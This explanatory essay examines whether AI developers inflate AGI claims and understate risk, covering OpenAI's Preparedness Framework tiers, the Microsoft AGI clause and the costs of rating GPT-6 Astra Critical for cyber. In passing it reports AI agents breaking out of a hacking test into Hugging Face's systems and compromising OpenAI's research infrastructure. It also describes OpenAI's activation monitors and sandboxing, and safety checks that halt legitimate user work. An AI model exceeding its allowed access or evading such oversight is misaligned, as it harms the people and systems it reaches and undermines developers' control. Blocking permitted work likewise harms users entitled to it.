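# Do AI developers rate their own models high on AGI and low on risk?

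## How AI developers grade their own models, and the suspected bias

Critics often suspect AI companies of overstating how close their models are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do, because such claims bring in money and prestige. They also suspect the companies of understating how dangerous the models are, because a high danger rating obliges a company to pay for safeguards and sometimes to hold a model back.

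AI developers judge their own models on both AGI and risk. They make claims about AGI in launch announcements, interviews and briefings for staff or investors. They publish danger ratings in the system card, a document released with a model to report its safety tests. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did both on 3 September 2026, when it released its model GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported the company's AGI claim in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) put the model in the company's highest danger tier for cyberattacks. Both ratings were high, whereas the suspected bias would produce a high rating for AGI and a low one for risk. Whether other cases fit that pattern better depends on what the two scales measure.

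### AGI ladders

The oldest yardstick is the definition in OpenAI's charter, a statement of its mission and principles. The charter defines AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*). This definition can be used to judge whether a system is AGI, but not how close it is to AGI. Developers have therefore drawn up AGI ladders, which are scales that describe how general and capable an AI system is, with no action tied to their levels.

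Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, wrote the best-known framework for grading AGI. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade a system separately on performance (how well it does a task) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). They grade autonomy, meaning how far a system works without a person directing it, on a third scale. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) defines the performance levels for general systems. Above the lowest level, "Emerging", a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than every human. A narrow system can also reach a high performance level. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", while the general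 systems of about 2024 had reached only "Emerging AGI".

The percentiles depend on which tasks somebody chooses, so they are less exact than they look. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of rival AGI definitions, credits the ladder with making generality explicit but faults it for leaving the link between percentiles and levels underspecified. It also finds no set procedure for revising the levels or the choice of tests, and notes that test selection, certification and revision remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the ladder.

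Google DeepMind researchers have since conceded part of this. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) write that the lack of a clear way to measure progress "fuels subjective claims". They divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose giving a system and a sample of people the same unpublished tasks, then reporting what share of the people the system beats on each faculty. An independent third party would audit the tasks and results. Burnell and colleagues do not think existing tests are good enough to do this reliably, since they leave large gaps in areas such as attention and learning. The comparison group has also changed from skilled adults to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who are easier to beat on specialist work.

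OpenAI's ladder reached the public through the press. In July 2024 Bloomberg obtained an internal document with five levels, which Axios listed in *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024):

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organization.

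PYMNTS, a payments news site that also followed up the Bloomberg report, describes two of the levels more fully. A Reasoner matches a person with a doctorate, and an Agent can spend several days acting for its user. OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at level 1 and "on the cusp" of level 2. According to Quartz, executives drew up the levels and could change them after feedback from employees, investors and the board. OpenAI also planned to show the scale to investors. None of the five levels is labeled AGI, which Goldman complained about at the time. Axios remarked that "human-level problem solving" could prove as hard to define as AGI itself.

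### Risk tiers

Danger ratings come from a different kind of document, the safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which abilities it regards as dangerous and what it will do about them. The framework sets out risk tiers, each with a degree of danger and the safeguards it requires. A threshold is the written description of when a model enters a higher tier. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve developers with such a policy. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, and nine set out conditions for halting a release.

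OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model is High in a category if it significantly increases the risk of such harm through existing routes, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. High has been the lowest tier since 2025, when OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in how it ran the policy.

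| Category | High: the model can | What OpenAI must then have in place | Critical: the model can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | give a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, towards making a known threat | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release | help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish with no human involved |
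| Cybersecurity | automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit flaws that matter in practice | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for outside release; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour for large-scale internal use | find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devise and run new kinds of attack from a general goal |
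| AI self-improvement | speed up OpenAI's researchers by a stated amount over 2024 | Security controls | automate AI research fully |

If a model is rated Critical in any category, OpenAI must stop developing it further until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The requirements for a High rating vary by category. In the table, a High rating for self-improvement triggers only security controls, so a developer has less to gain by avoiding it than by avoiding a High rating in the other two categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of the 2025 version, adds that the sections on safeguards barely address how sure OpenAI must be that they work, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

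The tiers measure what a model can do before safeguards. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request, with the best supporting software available, and treats the result as a lower bound on what users may later get the model to do. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation. OpenAI can therefore rate a model High and still release it as acceptably safe, because the release decision takes the safeguards into account.

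Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also sets thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but version 3.0 (February 2026) has none for cyberattacks. Anthropic still tests for that ability but has not committed to applying safeguards in response to the results, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) groups them under misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

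These differences make tiers hard to compare across companies. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on the extra harm a model would be expected to cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues note that the same model could therefore be rated High by OpenAI but fall short of Google DeepMind's threshold.

### Who decides, and what follows

At OpenAI the decision starts with automated tests, which the company runs on every covered model before release. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that suggests, but does not prove, that the model has reached the real threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study, such as trials by human experts. The scores inform the decision but do not settle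 it, because the framework allows "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions and can make them without the group. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside testers may take part if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and "when available and feasible", but decisions don't require the agreement of anyone outside the company.

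This is self-classification, in which the developer decides its own model's tier. Under outside classification, someone else would decide or confirm the tier. Anterola and colleagues observe that companies often rely on internal tests, which makes it hard for third parties to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says the team remains.

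The main difference between the two scales is that a risk tier can require a company to act. Morris and colleagues hoped that their levels would help people assess risk, but no level on their scale or OpenAI's carries such a requirement. A company that moves itself from Reasoners to Agents need not stop a training run or delay a launch, whereas a risk tier may require it to do both. In early August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, then still in development. That was enough for it to pause the internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September the company had settled on a Critical rating and had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release", according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

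The duty is still one that OpenAI wrote for itself. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, when Astra was near the Critical threshold, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Most of the framework dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

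### Three claims inside the suspicion

A costly tier and a free ladder make the suspicion plausible. It bundles together three claims, though, and each needs evidence of its own:

- Developers have an incentive to rate their models high on AGI and low on risk.
- That incentive changes the classifications they publish.
- Outside classification would correct the result.

Even a strong incentive might not change the tiers developers assign to their models, for instance if test scores are too clear to dispute or if staff would go public over a false rating. It is also unclear which ratings the incentive favors. Some observers think a frightening risk rating is good advertising for a powerful product, and if they are right, a developer gains from rating its model high on both AGI and risk.

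Even if developers do skew their ratings, outsiders would not necessarily do better. An outside body might repeat the developer's answer if it sees only what the developer chooses to show it, or if it depends on the developer for income. But outsiders could also catch honest mistakes, which would make them useful even if no developer had ever skewed a rating.

### What counts as a divergence

Only the claim about published classifications can be tested against the record of particular models, and only if the comparison is strict. A developer's public claim and its risk tier diverge when it claims more of a capability than the tier implies. Both have to concern the same model, capability and period. A chief executive's prediction of an automated researcher next year does not contradict a system card for a model on sale today, and neither does a boast about an unreleased model.

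By this standard, a model can be both "near AGI" and "low biological risk". Its level on the Google DeepMind scale depends on skill across most tasks, so it can still fail at any particular one. OpenAI's biological threshold depends on whether the model gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological weapon. A system could outdo half of all skilled adults at drafting contracts, keeping accounts and writing software and still be unable to tell a beginner why a laboratory culture keeps dying. The two ratings become harder to reconcile as the AGI claim gets stronger, and a developer that declared its model better than every human at nearly everything would have to explain why biology was an exception.

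The claims "automates our research" and "below the self-improvement threshold" are much more directly comparable. OpenAI defines its threshold for High self-improvement relative to its own researchers, so a public statement about how much of their work a model now does concerns nearly the same quantity. Whether the two claims contradict each other depends on the wording. A model can write most of a company's code while people still choose the experiments and interpret the results, and "automates" may refer to only a few routine jobs. Anyone alleging a divergence has to restate the public claim in the threshold's terms and show that the capability it describes meets the threshold.

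The top level of OpenAI's own ladder provides a sharper test. A level 5 AI can do the work of an organization, so it could presumably do the work of OpenAI, which includes AI research. OpenAI defines Critical self-improvement as the full automation of AI research. The company could therefore hardly claim level 5 for a model and place it in a lower tier for self-improvement.

A divergence would still not prove that financial incentives had biased the rating, since a marketing department and a safety team may use the same word in different senses without either meaning to mislead. The method would also miss a developer that underrates a model's danger but makes no public claims about its abilities, because there would be no claims to compare with the rating.

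## What a developer gains and loses by claiming AGI

Developers usually claim AGI when they release a new model, and sometimes when they raise funding, so any money or customers that follow may be a response to the product rather than the claim. Most evidence about what developers gain from claiming AGI is therefore weak. The exception is a contract between OpenAI and its early investor Microsoft, which for several years attached financial consequences to the term.

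### Investors

OpenAI was raising money for AGI before it had much to sell. When Microsoft first invested, in July 2019, OpenAI said its research needed "a lot of capital for computational power". It planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" because building a product would have meant changing its focus. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the announcement.

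The sums are now far larger. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its value at $852 billion. Anthropic filed the same month, after its last private funding round had valued it at $965 billion, or 20.5 times its yearly revenue at the current pace, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Investors who pay that multiple are paying mostly for future growth, so they have reason to listen to what a developer says about future models.

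Developers also need investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, counts about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, about a sixth of that. The commitments fall due over years and revenue will cover part of them, but a company in this position needs to keep investors interested.

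OpenAI's leaders have talked about the future while raising money. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, published a long post on the next phase of AI alongside the June IPO filing. In July, Altman said on *Invest Like the Best*, a podcast about investing, that AGI was very close and that the company's GPT-5.6 model was near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese report of the interview. In September, 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, an article from the Chinese technology site TMTPost, explicitly described OpenAI's forecast of an internal AGI system by the end of 2026 as part of a contest for capital.

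None of this measures how much the AGI label is worth to a developer. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term has "steered trillions of dollars in investment", but doesn't estimate how much would have gone into AI without it. Share prices don't isolate the label's value either. Microsoft's stock rose about 2% when it and OpenAI revised their agreement in October 2025, Fortune reported, but the revision also gave Microsoft a 27% stake in OpenAI and $250 billion in new cloud orders.

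Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has criticized "AGI" as imprecise and prefers "powerful AI", but investors still valued Anthropic above OpenAI. Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026. None of the ten main points that Mowshowitz takes from it concerns AGI by name, though one concerns something close to it. As Mowshowitz reads the document, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that its models build better models, and the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Investors seem to want the prospect of very capable AI, and a developer can offer them that without calling it AGI.

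### Recruits and customers

Executives have sometimes admitted that they announce such goals partly to attract staff. When Meta adopted general intelligence as an aim in January 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told *The Verge* that it was important to convey this aim because many of the best researchers want to work on more ambitious problems. His statement is good evidence of a motive, but it does not show how many researchers moved as a result, since researchers also consider pay, colleagues and access to computing power. A developer may also attract researchers with an ambitious goal without claiming to have reached it. Researchers who want to build AGI might even prefer a laboratory that has not yet built it.

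The case for claiming AGI to customers is even weaker. OpenAI told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model probably marked the start of AGI, but in its launch materials it marketed the model as "the world's best computer use model", one that works through browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs as an employee would. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) judged that this skill at using computers could matter more to businesses than the AGI claim. A finance department can test whether a model fills in a spreadsheet correctly, but it has no similar way to test for AGI and little reason to try.

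Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 also fit the common view that business customers buy whatever works best. Revenue rose 45% in three months to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz calls disappointing by the company's standards and attributes largely to a period when the practical quality of its models lagged behind its rivals'. Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Astra was on sale for only the last month of that quarter, and OpenAI launched it and claimed AGI on the same day, so the figures cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the claim.

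### Political standing

A company that governments believe is close to AGI can expect ministers and officials to listen to it. *AGI Hype*, a self-described exploratory essay, also treats talk of AGI as a way to escape regulation. It considers whether policymakers write rules for AGI or for today's narrower AI, and whether or not AGI arrives. If AGI arrives, the effect on the industry is unclear under either set of rules. If it does not, rules for today's AI would limit the companies' power, while rules for AGI would let them profit with few restrictions. On this reasoning, a developer would do best to keep attention on AGI and away from matters such as copyright and the concentration of power.

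The argument describes an incentive but gives no example of a law that talk of AGI weakened. It also holds only if lawmakers neglect one set of rules because they are working on the other, and they could write both. The essay concedes that fear of AGI often increases support for strict regulation, but argues that governments then set safety aside because they see AGI as an asset in a race with rival states.

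Claiming AGI does not by itself subject a developer to any new official check. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, pointed to a US government review of Astra. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that this review is voluntary and does not amount to clearance, and that Europe has no check before release.

Being important to a government also has disadvantages. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let its models be used for all lawful purposes, including domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could drive customers away however the courts rule. *Anthropic’s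 S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalization among the political risks in the prospectus. The dispute was about terms of use, not AGI, but a developer that persuades a government its product is decisive also gives that government a reason to want control of it.

### The Microsoft AGI clause

Under an agreement dating from 2019, Microsoft could sell products based on OpenAI's technology, but its commercial rights would end when OpenAI reached AGI. The two companies changed the terms several times, and Willison traces the changes through their announcements and press reports.

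| Terms | How AGI was to be established | What AGI would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | A declaration by OpenAI's board | Microsoft loses its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023 agreement, as reported in December 2024 | OpenAI has systems able to earn about $100 billion in total profits | Microsoft loses the same rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | Microsoft loses its exclusive rights, its access to research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but keeps models and products through 2032 |
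| April 2026 | AGI has no role | Nothing |

Under the original 2019 terms, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights, according to monkfrom.earth's *The Microsoft-OpenAI AGI Clause Is Dead. What Was It Doing?*. The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, and it left the board plenty of room for judgment. On paper, OpenAI gained from declaring early, since it could then keep its best systems for itself or license them to a competitor of Microsoft. Microsoft wanted the declaration to come as late as possible. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power and could have lost its main supplier by making a declaration that Microsoft thought false. The power to declare AGI was probably more useful to OpenAI as a threat in negotiations than it would have been if exercised.

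In December 2024 *The Information* reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it developed systems able to generate about $100 billion, the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. This removed most of the threat of an early declaration. A young company that was losing money could hardly argue that its systems were able to earn that much, and by the time it could, Microsoft could expect to collect the full return it was due.

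The profit test also made the contract's definition of AGI different from the usual one. A system that outperformed people at most jobs would have failed the test if competition kept prices low, while a less capable system might have passed if its market was very profitable. The wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits, so the companies could still have disagreed over a profit forecast.

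**October 2025: the expert panel.** OpenAI (2025) announced that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now continue through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. Three things still depended on the panel:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud service, lasted until AGI.
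- Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

The share was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, so early verification would have saved OpenAI $20 for every $100 of revenue. Microsoft would have lost that $20, but it owned about 27% of OpenAI, and its stake would have risen in value by roughly $5.40. It would therefore have been $14.60 worse off before tax, and still preferred late verification. OpenAI's other owners would have gained the same $14.60, so they still preferred early verification.

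But Microsoft had less reason to fear a declaration of AGI than before. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion, so if the news had raised OpenAI's value by 10%, Microsoft would have gained about $13.5 billion. A declaration would also have ended a limit on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI from OpenAI's technology.

The panel is the closest the industry has come to outside classification of AGI. It could reject a declaration that came too early, but it could do nothing if OpenAI reached AGI and did not declare it, because its work began only after a declaration. The announcement did not name the panel's members or describe a test.

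OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly on 27 February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it has been reached "remains the same". Neither had published the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the $100 billion test still applied. The incentives had not changed since October 2025.

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI made Microsoft's license non-exclusive and freed OpenAI to sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of Microsoft's revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a fixed total and, in OpenAI's words, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes Microsoft's business, both read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by reaching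 AGI, and in return it got a cap on the total. Microsoft accepted the cap and no longer had to worry about a declaration of AGI. The date of AGI no longer affects what either company gains or loses under the contract.

A little over four months later, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. When one asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). So OpenAI held back while a declaration could have saved it money, and made the claim once it no longer affected the contract. This is hard to reconcile with the view that OpenAI declares AGI whenever doing so is to its advantage. A formal declaration would have meant a fight with Microsoft and, from October 2025, an examination by experts, while the remark in September meant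 neither. Astra was also a better model than anything OpenAI had in April, which may be enough to explain why the company made the claim when it did.

### Legal and public costs

Securities law is strictest about the documents a company uses to sell its shares. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act, investors can sue over an untrue statement of an important fact in a registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in such a filing is not untrue merely because it turns out wrong, although it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A remark at a press briefing instead falls under the general anti-fraud rule, which requires investors to prove intent or recklessness.

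Brockman's wording at the Astra launch was safe by these standards. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, Axios reported. Vague wording gives further protection, because courts tend to dismiss suits over boasts too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. Regulators have had more success against concrete claims. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for false statements about how they used AI. Similarly, under consumer-protection law, a regulator that wanted to call "AGI" deceptive would first have to show what customers took it to mean.

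A company planning an IPO may not promote its shares until it has filed publicly, although it can still advertise its products. Anthropic kept its June notice to a few sentences, gave no price or number of shares, and stated that the notice was not an offer to sell. OpenAI was also preparing an IPO when it launched Astra, so it had another reason to present AGI as something for users to judge rather than as a reason to invest.

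Companies also have a legal reason to describe dangers at length in a prospectus, because investors find it harder to sue over a risk the company disclosed. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts about 69,800 words in the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warns there that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan calls the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, while Mowshowitz says Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down to sound like a normal company.

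In the same section, Anthropic told investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. It listed this as a hazard because a misbehaving model could undermine the work. A company that exaggerated such a claim to investors would risk a lawsuit, so the claim is better evidence of what the models do than a comment at a launch event.

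Elon Musk's lawsuit created a different legal risk. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had put commercial interests ahead of benefiting humanity. The original complaint asked the court to find that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was already AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's license. This reversed the usual positions, since a critic was insisting that OpenAI had built AGI and the company had strong reason to deny it. As long as the license depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, an executive who said it had could have given an opponent evidence to use in court. The April 2026 terms removed that risk for later models.

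The effect on public opinion is harder to estimate. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* reported that Altman has expressed regret for making AI seem "scary", so he presumably thinks that fear has hurt the company. Siegler expected Brockman's remark to add to the growing backlash against AI, because it would fill the headlines while people saw nothing change overnight. The claim also helps those who want tighter regulation, because they can quote the developer's own president.

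### A marketing term

What Altman says about AGI has varied with the occasion. In July 2026 he said it was very close. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) reports that a few days before the Astra launch, he told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and "like an irrelevant marketing term". The quotation is second-hand, since an AI system wrote the post and relied on the *Guardian*'s coverage. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", then added that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

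The two positions are compatible, because if AGI has no fixed meaning, nobody can show that Brockman used the term wrongly. Siegler, a technology columnist and former venture investor, concluded that OpenAI was treating AGI as the marketing term it had become. He blamed the company for much of the confusion, including the confusion over the Microsoft clause.

The confusion extends well beyond OpenAI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with language models, and had made the same argument in a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig. Joscha Bach, who helped to establish AGI as a research field, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than current models need. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, had been using Astra and found that it only did faster what Goertzel could already do alone. A developer can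 therefore find a respectable expert to support nearly any date for AGI, past or future.

Critics conclude that talk of AGI serves the companies. *AGI Hype* calls it a marketing strategy, a fundraising tool and a distraction for policymakers, and accuses OpenAI of lowering its standard for AGI. OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform humans, whereas a later OpenAI definition requires only performance comparable to theirs, which a reliable office assistant might reach. The essay does not claim to know what executives privately believe, and accepts that some may be sincere.

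Many of these people held the same views when those views were bad for business, which is good evidence that they are sincere. Goertzel, Shane Legg and Altman all took AGI seriously when they had no model to sell. Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s anyone who talked of building thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". Legg helped to popularize the term AGI in the early 2000s, years before he co-founded DeepMind. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

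A developer who has long believed that AGI is possible must still judge whether a particular model has reached it, and financial interest can influence that judgment without anyone lying. Investors may also prefer founders who expect AGI soon, in which case the founders with the most money will be unusually optimistic even if all of them are honest. A commenter on *AGI Hype* objected that AGI may be close whether or not Altman profits from saying so, and that if it is, a policy chosen only to resist hype would be a serious mistake. The essay's author agreed that outsiders should weigh research from across the field instead of relying on what the companies say.

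## What a high risk tier costs, and what it can bring

Unlike a claim of AGI, a high risk tier commits a developer to new work before it can sell the model. Most published figures on the cost of that work come from OpenAI's posts about its handling of Astra in August and September 2026. OpenAI chose what to publish and wanted to look careful, so the posts are a better guide to the kinds of cost than to the total.

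### Security, monitoring and delay

OpenAI tightened its security twice that summer, first after AI agents taking a hacking test at the company broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That incident had nothing to do with risk tiers and did not involve Astra. The second time was on 7 August, after OpenAI's preliminary Critical finding on Astra.

One of the largest setbacks came from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI would presumably have paused it whatever tier it gave Astra.

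The Critical finding then required the strictest security for all work on Astra. OpenAI began moving the paused work to safer systems, which run model-written code in sealed environments with several barriers between the code and the internet. OpenAI says it also began encrypting saved copies of the model and barred staff from using a new version until it had passed tests of its behavior. The company did not say how much the summer's security work cost, but wrote of "great cost and delays". OpenAI says safeguards for a Critical model apply during development "irrespective of deployment plans", so it has to pay for them even if it never sells the model.

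Monitoring is the only safeguard with a published cost estimate. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it processes, and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which adds roughly $20 to every $100 spent running a model. The company already required such monitoring when its stronger models used tools in training or tests. Because of the Critical finding, it extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and only that extension counts as a cost of the tier.

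Astra reached its first customers on 3 September, 27 days after the preliminary finding, so the finding could have delayed the release by four weeks at most. OpenAI also held back some larger training runs for later versions of Astra, and restarted the main one on 28 August. Even a short delay is risky when a competitor does not stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the delay as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

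The high risk tier also inconvenienced customers. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organizations and promised it to paying subscribers "in the coming days", Axios reported, so most people waited only briefly. OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It warned everyone else that its safety checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious link to security. Those interruptions conflict with its marketing of Astra as a tireless office worker. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but if a business has built Astra into its own software, the task ends.

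OpenAI did not publish how many honest users it stopped. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of disguised attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure measures how often Astra obstructs attackers and is little help in estimating lost sales. OpenAI had plenty of demand. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power. During such a shortage, monitoring costs more than its electricity because the same machines could be serving subscribers.

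A developer also can't predict how a government will react. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). A company that reports a dangerous ability may lose some control over who can buy the model.

### Where the computing power went

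OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the company's best data on the downside of the restrictions. It tracks the number of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) assigned to reinforcement learning. In the week after 7 August, the number assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

A 17.2% rise can replace most of a 59.2% fall only if the other models started with far more GPUs, about 2.9 times as many. For every 1,000 GPUs in use before the restrictions, OpenAI's percentages imply roughly this:

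| GPUs assigned to | Before | Week after 7 August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 255 | 104 | −151 |
| Other models | 745 | 873 | +128 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 | −23 |

Total use fell by only about 2%, because researchers put most of the GPUs taken from Astra to other uses. On those GPUs, OpenAI lost only the difference in value between the Astra work and the work that replaced it. If an hour on the other models was worth 80% of an hour on Astra, the company lost the equivalent of about 49 GPUs of Astra work, instead of the 151 it would have lost had the GPUs sat idle. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real ratio, but unless the replacement work was nearly worthless, the loss was well below what a 59% cut suggests.

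However, the week was unusual. OpenAI had shut down part of its training system on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and had brought it back with heavy restrictions. Astra work had therefore already shrunk, and most of what remained tested security and safety improvements. The August restrictions may have displaced much of this testing, so the data is a poor guide to what OpenAI would lose if it had to stop ordinary product work. The figures also leave out engineers' time and any sales lost to the delay.

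The substitution worked because about three-quarters of the GPUs were being used for models that the new rules did not cover. Once most of a developer's valuable work involves models above the threshold, the developer will have much less other work to switch to. Declaring the first Critical model will probably disrupt work less than declaring later ones, and the temptation to underrate models should grow with each generation.

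The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* drew a less comfortable conclusion from the same numbers: the computing power had "moved rather than stopped", even at a company that wanted the restriction to work. If a high tier does a developer little harm, the developer has little reason to avoid it, but the tier also does little to slow AI development as a whole.

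### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

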